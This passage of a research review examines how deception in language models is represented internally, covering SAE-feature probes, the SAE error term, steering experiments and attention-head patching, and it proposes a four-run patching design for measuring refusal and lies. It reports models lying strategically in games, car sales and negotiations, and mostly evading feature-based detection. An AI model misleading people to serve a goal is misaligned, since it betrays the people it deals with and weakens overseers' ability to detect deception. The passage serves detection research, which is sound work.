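*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) seems to point the other way. It trained new probes on SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B, and on most datasets they detected deception about as well as probes trained on the full activations, or slightly worse. The two results come from different models and tasks, but the way the probes were trained also makes them compatible. The Qwen3-8B probe kept the weights it learned on full activations, so it lost whatever it had read from the error. A new probe can learn to use features that carry similar information. If that happened here, the error adds little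 predictive information beyond what the features carry, even though a detector with fixed weights depends on it heavily. The study did not train a probe on the error alone, which would show how much information the features and the error share.

An older experiment on removing deception provides little evidence about the role of either the features or the error. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeatedly removed deception-related features from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and found that deception always came back. But Kapelko trained the model on deceptive statements after each removal, and a model can relearn almost anything from suitable examples. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over ten cycles. Without a control that removed random features, we can't tell whether this damage had anything to do with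 deception. The deception score was also calculated from the activity of SAE features, so it could not have detected a contribution from the error.

### Deception without instruction

A model deceives strategically when it misleads someone to serve a goal, without being told to lie. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a game where a player with a secret role can win by denying it. Every model lied at least once. Each model played between 2 and 30 trials, so the results are weak evidence of how often each one lies.

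SAE features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during these lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to prevent lying by strengthening or weakening over 100 features related to deception, but the model still lied. Similar changes to a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could control at least some topics.

These failures don't show that the lies came from the error, because the automatic labels may be wrong, or many features may each contribute so little that changing one has no visible effect. A second experiment gives these explanations some support. When a model could trade on inside information, the activity of unlabelled features separated the answers in which it made the trade from those in which it refused. However, the features that differed most concerned subjects such as trade execution and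 securities regulation, so the separation may reflect the wording of the prompts. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary.

Newer work measures strategic deception better. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five settings in which a model can gain by lying, including a card game, a car sale and a salary negotiation. The program stores the true cards, defects or offers, so it can label most lies without human judgement. To find where a model commits to lying, they cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many were deceptive. They called a sentence a commitment point if it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. In the four models tested, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive examples contained such a point.

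Merrill and Srivastava then replaced the outputs of a few attention heads during the commitment sentence with outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. Replacing the outputs of between 0.8% and 8.3% of a model's heads reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence (the geometric mean over its tokens) by 45.5% to 75.4%. Doing the same to random sets of heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. They also tried replacement outputs from unrelated deceptive examples, which worked less well than honest ones. So at least part of the reduction came from the honest content of the replacement, not just from disturbing the heads.

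The probability of one deceptive sentence is a continuous score, but a model that avoids that sentence can still lie in other words. When deception itself was measured, a brief intervention on the same heads in a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the average rate from 63.0% to 51.9%. These experiments changed attention heads and used no SAE, so they don't measure how much of the behaviour is carried by features or by error. The settings also have biases. In a maze game, for example, any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is an honest mistake.

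### Measuring the split

None of these studies ran a model on the error alone, so none provides all four runs. Doing all four for a refusal or a lie would require a replacement for each part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends taking replacements from a similar prompt that differs in one key respect. Such replacements show which model components respond to that difference, and they tend to disturb the model less than zeros or averages do.

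For a refusal, the partner of a harmful request could be a harmless request of the same length and form. For an instructed lie, it could be the same statement with an instruction to answer correctly. If ĥ′ and e′ are the partner's reconstruction and error, the four activations are

- intact: ĥ + e
- features only: ĥ + e′
- error only: ĥ′ + e
- neither: ĥ′ + e′, which equals the partner's activation h′

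The run with neither part then uses a real activation instead of an artificial one. If the researcher replaces the activations at every prompt token, this run's score for the first answer token is exactly the partner's score. The two mixed runs may still be off-distribution. Longer answers are also a problem, because each new token can draw on the original prompt through the layers below the replacement. The researcher would have to replace parts of the activation at the answer tokens too, probably with averages, because the partner prompt has no corresponding tokens.

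Each behaviour needs both a score and a rate:

| Behaviour | Score | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Log-odds of a refusal opening | Complete answers that a judge counts as refusals |
| Instructed lie | Logit of the wrong answer minus logit of the right one | Wrong answers |
| Strategic lie | Log-probability of a deceptive sentence minus that of an honest one | Sampled continuations labelled deceptive |

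For instructed lies, the test should contain equal numbers of true and false statements. An intervention that lowers M by 1 on every statement then raises the score by 1 on the true statements and lowers it by 1 on the false ones. The average doesn't change, so a general shift towards "False" doesn't count as a change in deception.

Four controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- **An unrelated change of equal length.** The researcher keeps e and adds the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the length of e′ − e. This estimates how much of the effect any similar disturbance would cause.
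- **An error from another prompt of the same kind.** If the error carries a general refusal signal, an error from a different harmful request should preserve more of the refusal score than one from a harmless request.
- **Prompts without the behaviour.** Harmless requests show whether removing the error changes the model's threshold or its ability to recognise harm. Instructions to answer truthfully show whether it merely makes the model less accurate.
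- **A second SAE.** If an SAE trained on conversations gives the error a much smaller share than one trained on web text, the larger share partly reflects features that the web-trained dictionary lacks.

The experiment would also need far more prompts than most of these studies used. The interaction combines four refusal rates. If all four are near 50% and the outcomes are independent, its standard error is 1/√n for n prompts. This is 22 percentage points with 20 prompts, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,100 prompts. Using the same prompts in all four runs would probably reduce the number needed, and using the continuous score may reduce it further.
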